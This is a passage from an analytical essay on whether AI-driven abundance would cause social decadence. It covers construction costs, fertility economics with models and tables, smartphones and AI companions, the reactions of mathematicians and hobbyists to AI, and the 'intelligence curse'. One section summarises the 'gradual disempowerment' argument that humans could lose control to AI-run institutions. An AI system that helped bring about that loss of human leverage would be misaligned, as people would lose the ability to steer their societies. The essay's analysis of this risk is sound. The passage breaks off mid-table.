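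The newspaper columnist Ross Douthat makes a broader argument in *The Decadent Society* (2020). He uses "decadence" to mean stagnation and decay in a society that remains rich and technologically advanced. The symptoms he lists include low birth rates, slow economic growth, political gridlock and a culture that keeps remaking old films. Unlike Ibn Khaldun, he doesn't expect an early collapse, and he thinks such a society could stay comfortable for a long time.

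The total fertility rate in the United States rose from about 1.7 in the mid-1970s to 2.1 in 2007, while construction productivity continued to fall. This divergence is hard to explain if a single loss of confidence drives both trends. It therefore counts against the claim that prosperity weakens births, ambition and institutions together, of which Douthat's book is probably the best modern statement.

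Cowen's complacency thesis has better support, though other explanations, such as ageing, account for much of the same evidence. The economists Fatih Karahan, Benjamin Pugsley and Ayşegül Şahin attribute roughly two-thirds of the fall in the start-up rate to slower growth in the labour force, which leaves less room for new firms. If they are right, this sign of ambition declined mostly because births had fallen earlier, and comfort had little to do with it. Ageing does less to explain why Americans move less often, because young people also move less than they used to.

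Regulation may help explain that. Peter Ganong and Daniel Shoag argue that housing rules have made productive cities too expensive for many workers to move to. It isn't complacency for a cleaner to stay in Mississippi if rents in San Francisco would use up the higher pay.

The number of new firms has also partly recovered. In 2023, Americans filed about 5.5 million applications to start a business, up from about 3.5 million in 2019. Most of those businesses will never employ anyone, but the increase is hard to reconcile with a steady loss of enterprise.

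### Cheap subways abroad and data centres at home

Some other rich countries build for much less than the United States, which suggests that wealth isn't what makes building expensive. Potter reports that the first stretch of New York's Second Avenue Subway cost $2.5 billion a mile, compared with $327 million for similar tunnelling in Berlin and $243 million in Barcelona. Spain is considerably poorer than the United States, but Germany has high wages, strong unions and extensive environmental law. Switzerland, which is at least as rich as the United States, also builds railways for much less than New York does. The Gulf monarchies' towers and reactors are further evidence that rich countries can build large projects.

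New York's high construction costs often have mundane causes. Potter notes that American transit agencies hand much of their design and management to consultants, then lack the staff to supervise them. For buildings, he points to New York's strict rules on tower cranes and a liability law that raises insurance costs. American lifts cost more than European ones partly because regulations require them to be bigger and a powerful union resists prefabrication. The union's resistance fits Olson's argument about interest groups, but the other problems look more like bad management and old laws that nobody has fixed.

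Building AI data centres is the most obvious recent exception to American slowness. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent around $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, and at the start of 2026 they planned to spend about $650 billion that year, mostly on computing. By comparison, the federal government spent nearly $700 billion at today's prices ($504 billion in 2016 dollars) on the entire Interstate system over about forty years. In 2024, Elon Musk's xAI got its first large computing cluster running in Memphis in 122 days, although it used an existing factory building.

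This is good evidence that rich Americans still want to attempt enormous things, but weaker evidence that the country has become good at building. Much of the money buys chips, many of them made in Taiwan, and some of it goes to sites abroad. In mid-2025, spending on data centre construction in the United States was running at only about $40 billion a year. A data centre is also easier to build than a subway, because its owner can choose among many sites, often on cheap land with few neighbours, in counties that want the tax revenue.

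Local opposition also slows the building of data centres when people live nearby. Data Center Watch, which tracks such opposition, counted $64 billion of American data centre projects that opponents had helped to block or delay between May 2024 and March 2025. Even some of the world's richest companies have had to withdraw plans after residents objected to the noise or the demand for water and electricity.

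### The wish to build and the power to object

The American evidence fits stronger opposition to building better than a weaker desire to build. Productivity has fallen most where permits take longest. If Americans had simply lost interest in building, developers would propose few projects and have little trouble getting them approved. Potter cites a survey in which a townhouse in San Francisco or New York cost nearly twice as much to build as a detached house in Houston or Dallas, a gap that regional differences in the desire for housing seem unlikely to explain.

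The opponents of I-696 were also determined. They organised, sued and negotiated for decades, and got most of what they wanted. Their effort doesn't appear in any measure of output because it went into shaping the road rather than building it.

Wealth probably contributes to this. A house is usually an American family's most valuable asset, and the more it is worth, the more its owners could lose from a highway or a block of flats next door. Richer owners can also pay for better lawyers. But the timing of the change and the experience of other countries suggest that wealth alone is not enough to slow building. Objectors also need laws that let them delay a project, and it helps them if somebody else pays for the concessions they win. These laws and funding arrangements differ greatly between equally rich places.

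Building codes can also change. European blocks of flats often have a single staircase, while most American codes require two in case of fire, which makes small blocks more expensive. Campaigners have persuaded several American jurisdictions to allow one. Other reforms have taken much longer. Supporters of tall timber buildings needed more than a decade to get them into the model building code, and some states still use editions from 2012 or 2015. Plumbers' unions have lobbied against replacing copper pipes with plastic ones, which are cheaper and easier to install.

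## Whether AI abundance would lower birth rates

AI abundance would change many of the conditions that affect birth rates, and some of the changes would encourage births while others would discourage them. People would have more money, and machines might do much of the work of raising a child. But people would also have better entertainment and fewer practical reasons to start a family, and many might lose their jobs years before the abundance arrived.

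### Ten times the wealth

The lottery studies allow a rough estimate of how money alone would affect births. With a wealth elasticity of 0.05, a society that became ten times richer would have about 1.12 times as many births (10^0.05). A fertility rate of 1.4 children per woman would rise to 1.57, still well below replacement.

Lottery winners could still earn the same wage as before, whereas AI abundance might leave people with almost no wage to give up. The formula for family size covers both changes:

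n = a(wT + D) / (g + wt)

In the invented example below, a woman has 40 working years (T) and spends 21 percent (a) of her lifetime budget on children. Each child takes four of those years (t) and $100,000 in goods (g).

| Situation | Yearly wage | Lifetime dividend | Full price of a child | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $50,000 | None | $300,000 | 1.4 |
| Same wage, ten times the budget | $50,000 | $18 million | $300,000 | 14 |
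| Wage falls by 90 percent and the dividend replaces it | $5,000 | $1.8 million | $120,000 | 3.5 |
| Wage falls by 90 percent, ten times the budget | $5,000 | $19.8 million | $120,000 | 35 |

The formula wrongly predicts families of 35 because it assumes that parents always spend the same share of their budget on children and never spend more on each child, so parents with ten times the money would have ten times as many children. Lottery winners behaved very differently. If parents instead spent about $3 million on each child, as Becker and Lewis's argument suggests very rich parents might, they would be back at 1.4 children.

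The lottery estimates have the opposite fault, because they leave out the fall in the price of a child. When the dividend only replaces lost pay, the woman is no richer than before, but the formula predicts 3.5 children instead of 1.4 because a year spent on childcare now costs her $5,000 in pay instead of $50,000. The real response to the lower price could be far weaker than this 150 percent rise and still matter, since births would have to rise by only another third to reach replacement from the 1.57 children that tenfold wealth would produce.

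The size of the response is hard to predict because no rich society has seen wages collapse while incomes rose. Higher pay for women tends to lower births, which suggests the effect is real. The Gulf women who had seven children each in the 1970s gave up little pay to do so, but laws and customs also left them few alternatives.

The formula also assigns no value to time outside a job. A parent with no wage to lose still gives up an evening to care for a crying baby. Under AI abundance, the parent would be giving up whatever else they could have enjoyed in that time. If people valued their free time as highly as they once valued their pay, raising children would be no less of a sacrifice than it is now.

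### A model with AI capital

*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) presents one of the few formal models of AI and births. "General equilibrium" means that wages, savings, investment and family size all adjust to one another.

The model has two generations, workers and retirees. Workers divide their time between jobs and children, save for retirement and receive company profits as dividends. Each child takes 19.5 percent of a worker's time but requires no spending. Yango chose that percentage so that households would have two children. Companies use labour, ordinary capital such as buildings, and AI capital, which includes software and computing equipment.

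AI can raise or lower wages in this model. It takes over some tasks, but it also makes companies more productive, so they want more labour for the tasks that remain. Which effect is larger depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily companies can replace labour with AI. Wages rise if it is below about 3, and Yango sets it at 2.

With that setting, a small, temporary improvement in AI raises output by about 0.11 percent and wages by 0.027 percent. Births rise very slightly because the income effect narrowly outweighs the higher opportunity cost of time. An equally large improvement in retirees' survival lowers births by about 0.2 percent, since people who expect a longer retirement save more and have fewer children.

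Solving the household's side of the model shows where the effect comes from:

n = (1 + d/w) / (κ(2 + βγ))

Here d is the dividend, w the wage, κ the share of time each child takes, β the weight people give to the future (0.96) and γ the chance of surviving into retirement (0.93). Without dividends, the wage drops out of the equation because its two opposing effects cancel. For a given life expectancy, births therefore rise only if dividends grow faster than wages.

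With Yango's numbers, dividends are worth about 13 percent of a full-time wage. If wages halved and dividends stayed the same, the household equation would give 2.2 children per household instead of 2. If wages fell by 90 percent, it would give about 4. Yet Yango reports that births fall when AI replaces labour so closely that wages decline, presumably because of what happens to dividends elsewhere in the model.

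The tiny effect in the main results is weak evidence about AI abundance. Yango studied small changes in an economy where people still earn most of their income, and considers it implausible that machines could substitute very closely for workers, because estimates of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital run from about 0.4 to 1.3. Those estimates are based on earlier machines, whereas AI abundance means that machines can do most jobs. The model also leaves out leisure, so every hour a worker does not spend on a job goes to children, and shorter working hours in the model always mean larger families.

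### Machines that do the housework

Cheaper childcare is probably the most direct way AI could raise births. Yanagimoto (2026), in *A Quantitative Model of Non-Marriage and Fertility*, followed Japanese households and measured how a first child changes the parents' week. A year after the birth, mothers spent about 59 more hours a week on housework and childcare, 25 fewer on paid work, and 34 fewer on leisure. Fathers spent 8 more hours on housework and childcare and 7 fewer on leisure.

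*Artificial intelligence and fertility* (Adserà, 2025) describes a survey of 65 AI researchers in Japan and Britain about 17 household tasks. The researchers estimated that within ten years machines could take over 39 percent of the time people spend on those tasks. The figure was 44 percent for housework but only 28 percent for care. If machines took over 28 percent of the new Japanese mother's extra work, she would save more than 16 hours a week, about half the leisure she loses. In the example above, cutting the time each child takes by 28 percent would raise births at today's wage from 1.4 to 1.7 children per woman.

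Machines that did housework would save the most work in families where the father does little of it. If a machine did the laundry, a couple would have less to disagree about, and Goldin's explanation of South Korea's low birth rate suggests that this could matter a good deal to how many children people have.

But the time that earlier household technology saved did not all go to children. Adserà notes that twentieth-century appliances cut women's housework and helped them take paid jobs. Gulf families have had cheap live-in help for decades, and their births still fell by more than half. It is also unclear how much childcare parents would want to hand over. A robot that washes bottles at night would probably sell well, but many parents would be reluctant to let one raise their child.

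### Better ways to spend an evening

More attractive leisure could lower births even if raising children became cheap. In a 2021 Japanese survey that Yanagimoto uses, 27 percent of single men and 31 percent of single women aged 25 to 34 said they were unmarried partly because they liked the freedom. Between a fifth and a quarter mentioned hobbies. The most common reason was not having met the right person.

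In Yanagimoto's model, single people meet possible partners at random and marry if both expect to be better off. Couples share money but bargain over free time, and the partner with the higher wage gets more of it. Better games and social media make free time more valuable, which makes both marriage and children less attractive.

Yanagimoto fitted the model to Japan in 2019–2023, then changed leisure technology, women's wages and the division of housework to match 2005–2009. Together, these changes account for 73.1 percent of the fall in fertility and 21.1 percent of the fall in marriage. Leisure technology contributed most to the fall in fertility. However, it enters the model as the weight people place on free time. If people came to value free time more for another reason, such as the shift in priorities that Kearney and Levine describe, the model would count that as leisure technology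 too.

### Smartphones and births since 2007

The arrival of smartphones is a more direct test of whether new technology can lower birth rates. Apple released the iPhone in June 2007. The number of births per 1,000 American women aged 15 to 44 had been fairly stable since 1980, but it fell by 22 percent between 2007 and 2024.

Until February 2011, Americans could use an iPhone only on AT&T's network. *Is the iPhone Birth Control?* (Myers and Hooper, 2026) compared 914 counties where AT&T's mobile internet reached more than 90 percent of people with 1,399 counties where it reached fewer than 10 percent, giving more weight to the low-coverage counties that most resembled the high-coverage ones. It estimates that access to the iPhone reduced births by 4.5 to 8.0 percent among women aged 15 to 19 and by 3.2 to 6.6 percent among those aged 20 to 24, with smaller effects at older ages.

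Applied to the whole country, those estimates would explain 33 to 52 percent of the fall in births between 2007 and 2011. Myers and Hooper repeated the test with the networks of Verizon and Sprint, which did not sell iPhones at the time. Their coverage had no effect on births, which suggests that the result does not come from mobile internet in general.

In *Did the iPhone Cause the Baby Bust?*, Dowd objects that AT&T did not choose its territory at random. The counties it covered were much more urban than the others, and their median household income was $74,000, compared with $56,300. The worst American recession in decades began six months after the iPhone went on sale, and the housing crash hit cities especially hard. One of the two statistical methods also relied so heavily on a few low-coverage counties that it effectively used only 77 of the 1,399.

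Dowd also doubts that early iPhones could have had such a large effect. Only 12 to 13 percent of Americans aged 20 to 24 owned one in 2011, and Instagram had launched in October 2010. If only owners changed their behaviour, their births would have had to fall by roughly a quarter to a half to produce the estimated drop. Phones can affect people who don't own one, for instance when their friends stop going out, but the estimated effect still seems too large for a device that was slow at playing video. Some effect is plausible, but the estimate of a third to a half is probably too high.

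Hudson and Moscoso Boedo (2026), in *The Collapse of Teen Fertility in the Digital Era*, used terrain instead. Networks are more expensive to build in hilly areas, so ruggedness helps to predict which American counties got good coverage. They found that teenage births fell more where coverage was better, and that mobile coverage had a similar effect in England and Wales, where contraception is free. Conceptions among under-18s there fell by 1.3 percent a year before 2007 and by 8.9 percent a year afterwards.

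They explain this as a tipping point. Each teenager wants to be wherever the others are, so once enough of them are on their phones, those who would rather meet in person have nobody to meet. Between 2003 and 2019, the time American teenagers spent socialising in person fell from 68 minutes a day to 38, while their time on computers for fun rose from 22 minutes to 96.

The women's ages make this weaker evidence that women want children less. Across 128 countries, the economists found a sharp break in teenage births, a modest one among women in their early twenties, and none among women over 25 once they had removed each country's general trend. Many teenage pregnancies are accidents, so if fewer girls become pregnant because they stay home with their phones, that doesn't mean they have given up on having a family.

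*Wide and Shallow* (Hudson and Moscoso Boedo, 2026) extends the argument to adults. In its model, close relationships fade without time in person, while phones make it very easy to have many shallow ones. Between 2003 and 2024, the time Americans aged 25 to 34 spent on games and computers rose from 16 to 50 minutes a day. In the model, 43 percent of the fall in American fertility would not have happened if phones had remained as expensive as in 2007. That figure depends on the model's assumptions about relationships, so it is weaker evidence than the comparisons between counties.

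Hudson and Moscoso Boedo attribute about 70 percent of the decline in children per American adult to fewer people being married. But they also cite research from Finland, where about three-quarters of the fall in first births since 2010 occurred among people already living with a partner. Phones therefore cannot have lowered Finnish births mainly by keeping people from meeting, though they may have harmed existing relationships too.

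### AI companions

AI companions, chatbots that play the part of a friend, girlfriend or boyfriend, compete with human partners more directly than phones do. Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues (2026), in *Secret Soulmates*, surveyed Americans aged 18 to 30 who had a human partner and found that 15 percent regularly used a romantic chatbot. Half of those users wished their partner would behave more like the chatbot. The users also had less stable relationships, but the survey cannot show whether chatbots caused the instability or unhappy partners sought them out.

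Other figures suggest deep attachment is less common. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026) found that fewer than 10 percent of people aged 25 to 34 reported an emotional bond with an AI system, the highest share of any age group. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) analysed 1,506 posts from an online forum for people with AI companions. Only 1.1 percent explicitly described replacing human relationships with AI. Most of the other posters were single or did not mention a partner, so the posts don't show how many would otherwise have looked for one.

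Small studies of AI romance have found effects in both directions. Chen (2026), in *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, followed 16 young adults who were romantically involved with AI companions. They felt better, learned social skills and became more confident about waiting for a partner who would treat them well. But they also lost interest in dating people, and described the relationship as a drug they could not quit. Dolan (2025), in *Are AI lovers replacing real romantic partners?*, describes a study with similarly mixed results. People who felt a real connection with a virtual partner were less interested in marriage, while those who gained emotional satisfaction and a sense of competence were more open to it.

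None of this research measures births. In *Digital Desire*, Grace, Li and Ajao-Rotimi reviewed 32 studies and concluded that AI relationships could plausibly delay or prevent childbearing, but that only long-term research could confirm an effect on whole populations. If one person in ten remained childless because of an AI companion and everyone else behaved as before, a fertility rate of 1.4 would fall to 1.26. That would cancel most of the gain in fertility from becoming ten times richer.

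AI companions are also still at an early stage, and future ones may be much more attractive. Governments may try to limit them. Chinese regulators have already warned companies against designing AI to replace social interaction, according to The Star's *Women are falling in love with AI. It's a problem for Beijing* (2026).

### Losing work before the abundance arrives

Of the ways AI could lower birth rates, economic insecurity has the best evidence. Adserà reviews many studies that found unemployment and unstable contracts reduce childbearing. When American factories closed or bought robots, men without much education earned less and became less likely to marry. In the past, a rise in teenage births sometimes offset part of the decline in births, but teenage births are now too rare for that.

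AI's effect on birth rates may depend on whose pay it lowers. Adserà cites International Monetary Fund research which found that women and well-educated workers hold more of the jobs that AI can affect, though many of them may become more productive instead of losing work. If men lost more pay than women, fewer couples might marry. If women lost more, they would give up less income by taking time off to have a child, but couples who depend on two salaries could feel too poor to have one.

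People who keep their jobs may not get more free time either. Adserà cites evidence that some workers whose jobs AI complements end up working longer hours, partly because employers can use AI to monitor them.

Such effects should fade if secure abundance eventually arrives, but it would come too late for many women to have children. A woman who postpones her first child at 32 and regains her security at 47 will probably never have one. A difficult fifteen-year transition could therefore leave a generation with fewer children, even if AI abundance later encouraged births.

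### Heirs, carers and the child's own dividend

State pensions have made people less dependent on their children in old age, and robots that cook, lift and keep people company would reduce that dependence further. Companies in Japan and South Korea already sell devices for elderly care, including Paro, a robot designed to comfort people. The effect on births would probably be larger in poor countries, where many parents still depend on their grown children.

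How abundance would affect the wish for an heir is harder to assess. A family that owns shares in AI companies might want someone to inherit them, but would have no reason to want several heirs. Like the Greeks Polybius described, it might prefer one rich child to three less rich ones. Most people would have less reason to worry about dividing an inheritance if every citizen received a comfortable income from birth.

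The effect on births would depend much on whether children received their own dividend. A payment of $10,000 a year until age 18 would total $180,000, more than the $100,000 in goods a child needs in the example above. Parents would then make money on each child, at least before counting their time. If only adults received the dividend, each child would reduce what was left for everyone else in the household. A government could change who receives the dividend fairly easily, unlike most other influences on births.

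### Longer lives and later births

In Yango's model, longer lives lower births mainly because people have to save for a longer retirement. That reason would matter much less if a dividend supported people for life. But longer healthy lives might encourage people to put off having children, and unless medicine also extended the fertile years, some would wait until they could no longer have them.

Adserà describes AI's growing use in fertility treatment, where it helps doctors choose embryos, judge the quality of eggs and sperm, and plan hormone treatment. The direct effect on birth rates is likely to be modest, since even Israel's generously funded fertility treatment accounts for only about one birth in 20. Adserà also expects wealthier couples to benefit most wherever the state does not pay. Treatments that let women safely have children in their fifties would have a much larger effect,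 since many people now have fewer children than they wanted because they started late.

Longer lives would also make low fertility less of a threat to the size of the population. If nobody died and fertility stayed at 1.4 children per woman, each generation would be about two-thirds the size of the last. A thousand people would have about 2,000 descendants in all, so the population would level off at about 3,000 instead of dwindling.

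### Further decline, recovery or no forecast at all

Standard forecasts show fertility rates continuing to fall. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* projects that the average rate across 130 countries and territories will fall from 1.98 in 2023 to 1.76 by 2038, compared with projections of 1.81 from the United Nations and 1.66 from the Global Burden of Disease project. It also projects that none of the 44 populations that were already below 1.5 will rise back above that level by 2038. These projections rely on patterns from a world in which most adults work for a living.

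The economics writer Noah Smith is among those who expect births to decline further as technology advances. The case for this view is that phones and streaming already compete with family life, and AI will produce more attractive substitutes while removing practical reasons to have children. Myers herself thinks phones may go on affecting births for years, as she told Horsley (2026), in *Can smartphones help explain the drop in birth rates?*

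The journalist James Pethokoukis is more hopeful. In *Reversing the global fertility collapse*, published in Faster, Please!, he doubts that child allowances or flexible working could reverse the decline, but suggests that AI-driven growth might. If people became rich enough to work far less, they might use some of the extra time and money to have larger families. He points out that the rich already seem to have more children than the poor. Other optimists expect robot nannies to remove much of the drudgery of parenthood and leave the enjoyable parts.

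The two sides disagree mainly about what people would do with free time, and the little evidence available favours the pessimists. People who received payments in the Texas and Illinois trial worked less and rested more, but did not have more children. The payments were too small and brief to settle the question.

The economist Scott Sumner thinks such forecasts are close to worthless. In *Fertility and the AI event horizon*, he imagines a middle scenario in which billions of robots do nearly all the work and everyone lives like a billionaire. He can picture births falling even lower because people have so many "fun toys", or large families becoming the centre of life because parenthood is easier and few people have jobs. He says he has "absolutely no idea" which to expect.

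Sumner is cautious partly because of China's one-child policy. The country's birth rate had fallen steeply before the policy began in 1980, then rose, and did not fall back to its 1980 level until 1993. When the policy ended in 2015, births increased for two years and then fell sharply. The government punished people for having a second child, yet this had little obvious effect on the trend, so economists should be modest about predicting how robots will affect birth rates.

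He is right about the long run, because the price of a parent's time and the appeal of leisure could change far beyond anything researchers have measured. His argument applies less to women in their late thirties. Most of them will finish having children within about ten years, so unless AI abundance arrives very soon, their decisions will depend on the jobs, housing and partners available to them now.

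## Whether AI abundance would weaken ambition, institutions and human influence

Nobody can yet observe births under AI abundance, but AI has already surpassed people at several activities that used to take years of effort. The reactions of people in those fields are early evidence about ambition. They are weaker evidence about whether governments and companies would keep serving people they no longer needed, or whether people's actions would still change the course of events. People could remain ambitious under a government that ignores them, and people without ambition could still own and control the machines.

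### Mathematicians since AI began proving theorems

In May 2026 an AI model disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. An AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow, followed in September. On October 6 OpenAI released solutions to more than 700 other open problems.

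*Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions, almost all before the October release. The table combines the survey's results with figures that the writer Alberto Romero took from its charts. In *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (2026), Romero calls them a picture of a dying field.

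| Question | Gloomier answer | More hopeful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics, compared with a couple of months earlier | Lower: 70% | Higher: 9% |
| Motivation to do research | Less: 77% | More: 10% |
| Getting a permanent academic job | Harder: 76% | Easier: 7% |
| Using AI for research | Dislike it: 55% | Like it: 31% |

The survey spread through departmental mailing lists and word of mouth, so people with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer. Brandenberger and her colleagues call it an informal temperature check. It also records how people felt during a turbulent few months, and many who now doubt their future in mathematics may stay in the field.

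In their written answers, respondents described at least two separate worries. Some feared for their jobs. One imagined a university administrator choosing $2,000 worth of AI use over a $40,000 postdoctoral grant because it was cheaper. AI abundance would make losing a job much less painful, since an unemployed mathematician could live well. Others had lost the sense that their work mattered, which a dividend wouldn't restore. One had already avoided at least two projects because AI might solve the problem first.

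These people had not grown rich or comfortable, so neither of their worries resembles the decay that Ibn Khaldun described. Some felt they had to work harder than before to keep up with colleagues who used AI. If their ambition is weakening, it is because machines can do what they hoped to do. AI abundance would bring such machines along with wealth, so the modest effect of lottery prizes on work may be a poor guide to how abundance would affect ambition.

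A minority of respondents were untroubled. "I just wanted to know, and however I get to know is fine," one wrote. In *Mathematics of the Future* (2026), Etingof and Gerovitch of MIT's mathematics department argue that the profession should move in that direction, caring less about who proved what first and more about understanding, judgment and explaining ideas to others. Mathematicians would still have plenty to do, but the work might suit different people. One respondent expected "a different crowd" to take up mathematics if AI solved all the concrete problems, and another thought digesting machine proofs would be an unpleasant job.

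### A hobby that AI made too easy

Game decompilation is a useful comparison because most people who do it are unpaid. They reconstruct a video game's source code from the finished program, which used to take a team of volunteers years for even a moderately sized game. The website decomp.dev displayed each project's progress, and watching the numbers rise kept volunteers motivated.

In October 2026 its pseudonymous founder, Encounter, announced that the site would close because AI had broken the community side of the hobby. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reports that people were taking half-finished projects, completing them with AI and contributing little in return. Encounter could no longer tell which projects people were leading, and thought the progress bars had become "a hollow numbers game".

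People are still decompiling games. Koebler describes a surge in new AI-assisted projects, and Rétrologie's *decomp.dev, qui suit les décompilations, ferme son index* reports the end of the site's public index, not of decompilation itself. The explanation also comes from one disappointed administrator. Still, the case suggests that AI can spoil a difficult pursuit even when nobody's pay is at stake, because volunteers lose the shared effort and the recognition it brought.

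### Chess and Go after the computers won

Chess has thrived since IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The largest chess website has more than 250 million registered members, according to *Chess.com Reaches 250 Million Members*, and has gained 150 million since early this decade. Many of those accounts are surely dormant, so a better measure is the 10 million people who use the site each day, a figure from CVC, an investment firm that has agreed to put money into it. That is still far more than the number who played online before Deep Blue's win.

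The evidence from the board game Go is more mixed. Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, lost to Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo in 2016 and retired three years later. He says in The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol* that the program influenced his decision. But Go was losing young players in South Korea long before AlphaGo, so AI can't have caused that earlier decline. 김 (2014) reports in *아동바둑교실 침체원인과 활성화 방안 연구* that the country had more than 1,000 children's Go schools in the early 1990s and only 300 by 2014.

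The best Go players still take the game seriously. In July 2026 the world number one, Shin Jin-seo, played three games against the program KataGo in a television studio and won two. *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* (권, 2026) treats his wins as a triumph for human intelligence. Professionals usually need a head start to beat such programs, so the match is better evidence of continuing interest than of human superiority.

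Mathematics and chess probably differ because once a computer proves a theorem, nobody else can be the first to prove it, while a computer's win at chess leaves every other game still to be played. Ambition therefore seems safest where people compete with one another, and most at risk where they want to produce a result nobody has produced before.

### Purposes that survive in a solved world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) is the most thorough attempt to work out what people could still strive for if effort were unnecessary. It describes a "solved world", where technology has gone about as far as it can and people govern themselves well. Bostrom calls the loss of paid work only "shallow redundancy". Under "deep redundancy", leisure activities would lose their practical point too. People would have no need to exercise if a pill kept them fit, or to browse in shops if a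 machine could choose better for them. A robot might even do much of a parent's job more skilfully.

Bostrom suggests five things that could still make such a life good:

- pleasure
- absorbing experiences, such as contemplating beauty or truth
- activities that people do for their own sake
- artificial purposes
- ties to other people and to a culture

Artificial purposes and ties to others matter most for ambition. An artificial purpose is a goal that people adopt so that they have something to strive for. A golfer wants to get the ball into the hole by hitting it with a club, so a robot that dropped it in for her wouldn't help, because her own effort is part of the goal. Ties to others can create purposes that nobody had to invent. If a man promised his grandmother that he would keep up a family tradition, or his daughter wants him at her bedside, a machine can't take his place.

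Chess fits this analysis well, but decompilation shows that, in practice, an artificial purpose shared by a group needs rules the group can enforce. Chess websites work hard to catch and ban players who consult a computer. Encounter had no reliable way to tell human work from AI work, so volunteers couldn't protect the challenge they had chosen.

A sceptic will say that golf is a poor substitute for curing cancer. Bostrom largely accepts that people would lose something, since nobody's effort would be needed to prevent a disaster, but he thinks gains in other values could outweigh that loss. He may well be right about what a good life could contain, but his analysis doesn't predict what people would choose. Recipients in the Texas and Illinois trial mostly used their extra time to rest.

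### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), an essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, extends the idea of the resource curse from oil to AI. A state that depends on its people's work has a selfish reason to educate them, keep them healthy and give them some say. Drago and Laine fear that this reason will become much weaker if states draw their revenue from AI instead.

If AI cuts wages, governments will have less financial reason to fund education. Suppose an extra year of schooling costs the government $15,000 and raises a pupil's lifetime earnings by $60,000. At a tax rate of 30 percent, the government gets back $18,000, so even a ruler who cares nothing for children has a financial reason to pay for it. If AI cuts wages by 90 percent, the same year of schooling adds only $6,000 to earnings and $1,800 to tax revenue. The government might still fund schools because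 voters want them or because education is good in itself, but it would no longer make money by doing so.

Drago and Laine expect companies to automate junior jobs first and work upward. They also worry that ambition could achieve less. Today a talented person without money can sometimes become rich or powerful because others need her talent. If money could buy equally good work from AI, people who already had money would need fewer such allies. The existing ranking of rich and poor might then become harder to change, and even a very driven young founder could fail to move up.

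Norway is an obvious counterexample, and Drago and Laine accept that strong institutions can protect a country. The Gulf monarchies are harder for the theory to explain, because their rulers spent heavily on citizens whose work they barely needed. But those citizens got little political power, so the Gulf fits the theory's claim about bargaining better than its claim about investment.

Democracies also spend heavily on people whose work they don't need. Most rich countries support pensioners generously because pensioners vote, and because younger people have parents and expect to grow old themselves. If abundance meant that a comfortable life for everyone took 2 percent of what machines produced, a government would need only slight goodwill to provide it. But relying on slight goodwill for centuries would be risky, particularly if recipients had no way to restore the payments once a government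 stopped them.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and his colleagues, argues more broadly that people could lose control of their future without any AI system rebelling. Economies, governments and cultures currently serve human interests partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to run them. A company has to offer jobs that somebody will accept, and a dictator needs soldiers who will obey.

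As AI takes over each role, that second protection disappears and deliberate steering weakens. A company that replaces its staff with AI gains an advantage, so its competitors have to follow. More income then goes to the owners of machines, who can spend it lobbying for friendlier laws and shaping public opinion, which makes further automation easier. Each step may look sensible to whoever takes it. Kulveit and his colleagues argue that many small steps could add up to an existential catastrophe, one that permanently destroys humanity's prospects.

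*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) challenges such scenarios for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. AI development depends on chip factories, power grids, enforceable contracts and a good deal of political peace. If institutions deteriorated badly enough to stop serving people, they might also stop supporting the AI industry, and the process could stall. But a government could neglect its citizens' interests and still keep the power stations running.

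AI might also strengthen people's deliberate control. Someone without time to read a 900-page planning law could ask an AI system to read it and object on her behalf. Shareholders already control companies whose products they couldn't make themselves. Whether this happens depends largely on whether AI systems reliably follow the instructions of the people they are supposed to serve, and whether ordinary people have systems as capable as those that governments and large companies use.

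These theories describe people losing leverage, whereas the warnings about decadence they are often grouped with describe people losing the will to act. When dockworkers strike at an ordinary port, ships wait and the owners lose money. At a fully automated port, the same workers could march every day with as much determination, and the cranes would keep unloading. The sign of lost leverage would be citizens who vote, organise and complain but find that little changes, while in a decadent society they wouldn't bother.

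The remedies also differ. Restoring people's willingness to endure hardship would not help the dockworkers, but legal rights might. The opponents of Interstate 696 relied on laws and courts rather than on withholding their labour, and people could keep that kind of leverage after automation as long as governments obey the courts.

### A shrinking population and the end of growth

People have also mattered because they have ideas. Chad Jones, who co-wrote "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", built a model in which this makes population decline far more serious than it first appears. He explains it in *Ben Jones & Chad Jones on Economic Growth in the Long Run*, the transcript of a GovAI seminar held around 2020.

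Jones starts from Paul Romer's point that ideas don't run out when people use them. Two people can't eat the same apple, but a billion can use the same theorem. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, A, and not on ideas per head. In a simplified form of the model, that stock grows according to

growth rate of A = α × N / A^β

N is the number of people, α measures how good each is at finding ideas, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the stock of ideas, A, grows. If N grows steadily, living standards can rise forever, which Jones calls the "expanding cosmos". If N shrinks by a constant percentage every year, A approaches a ceiling, and living standards stagnate while the population vanishes. Jones calls this the "empty planet", after a book by Darrell Bricker and John Ibbitson.

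The ceiling exists because a shrinking humanity has only a limited amount of thinking left to do. If the population falls by 1 percent a year, all future people together will live about 100 times as many years as today's population lives in one. Writing g for the present growth rate and η for the yearly rate of population decline, and assuming that income rises in proportion to A, the final level of income is

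final income / present income = (1 + βg/η)^(1/β)

If β is zero, ideas get no harder to find and the right-hand side becomes e^(g/η). The table assumes that incomes now grow by 2 percent a year. The last column uses a β of 3, close to what Jones and his co-authors estimated for the American economy.

| Yearly population decline | Fertility rate that would produce it | Final income if ideas get no harder to find | Final income if β is 3 |
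|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | About 1.8 | 55 times today's | 2.4 times today's |
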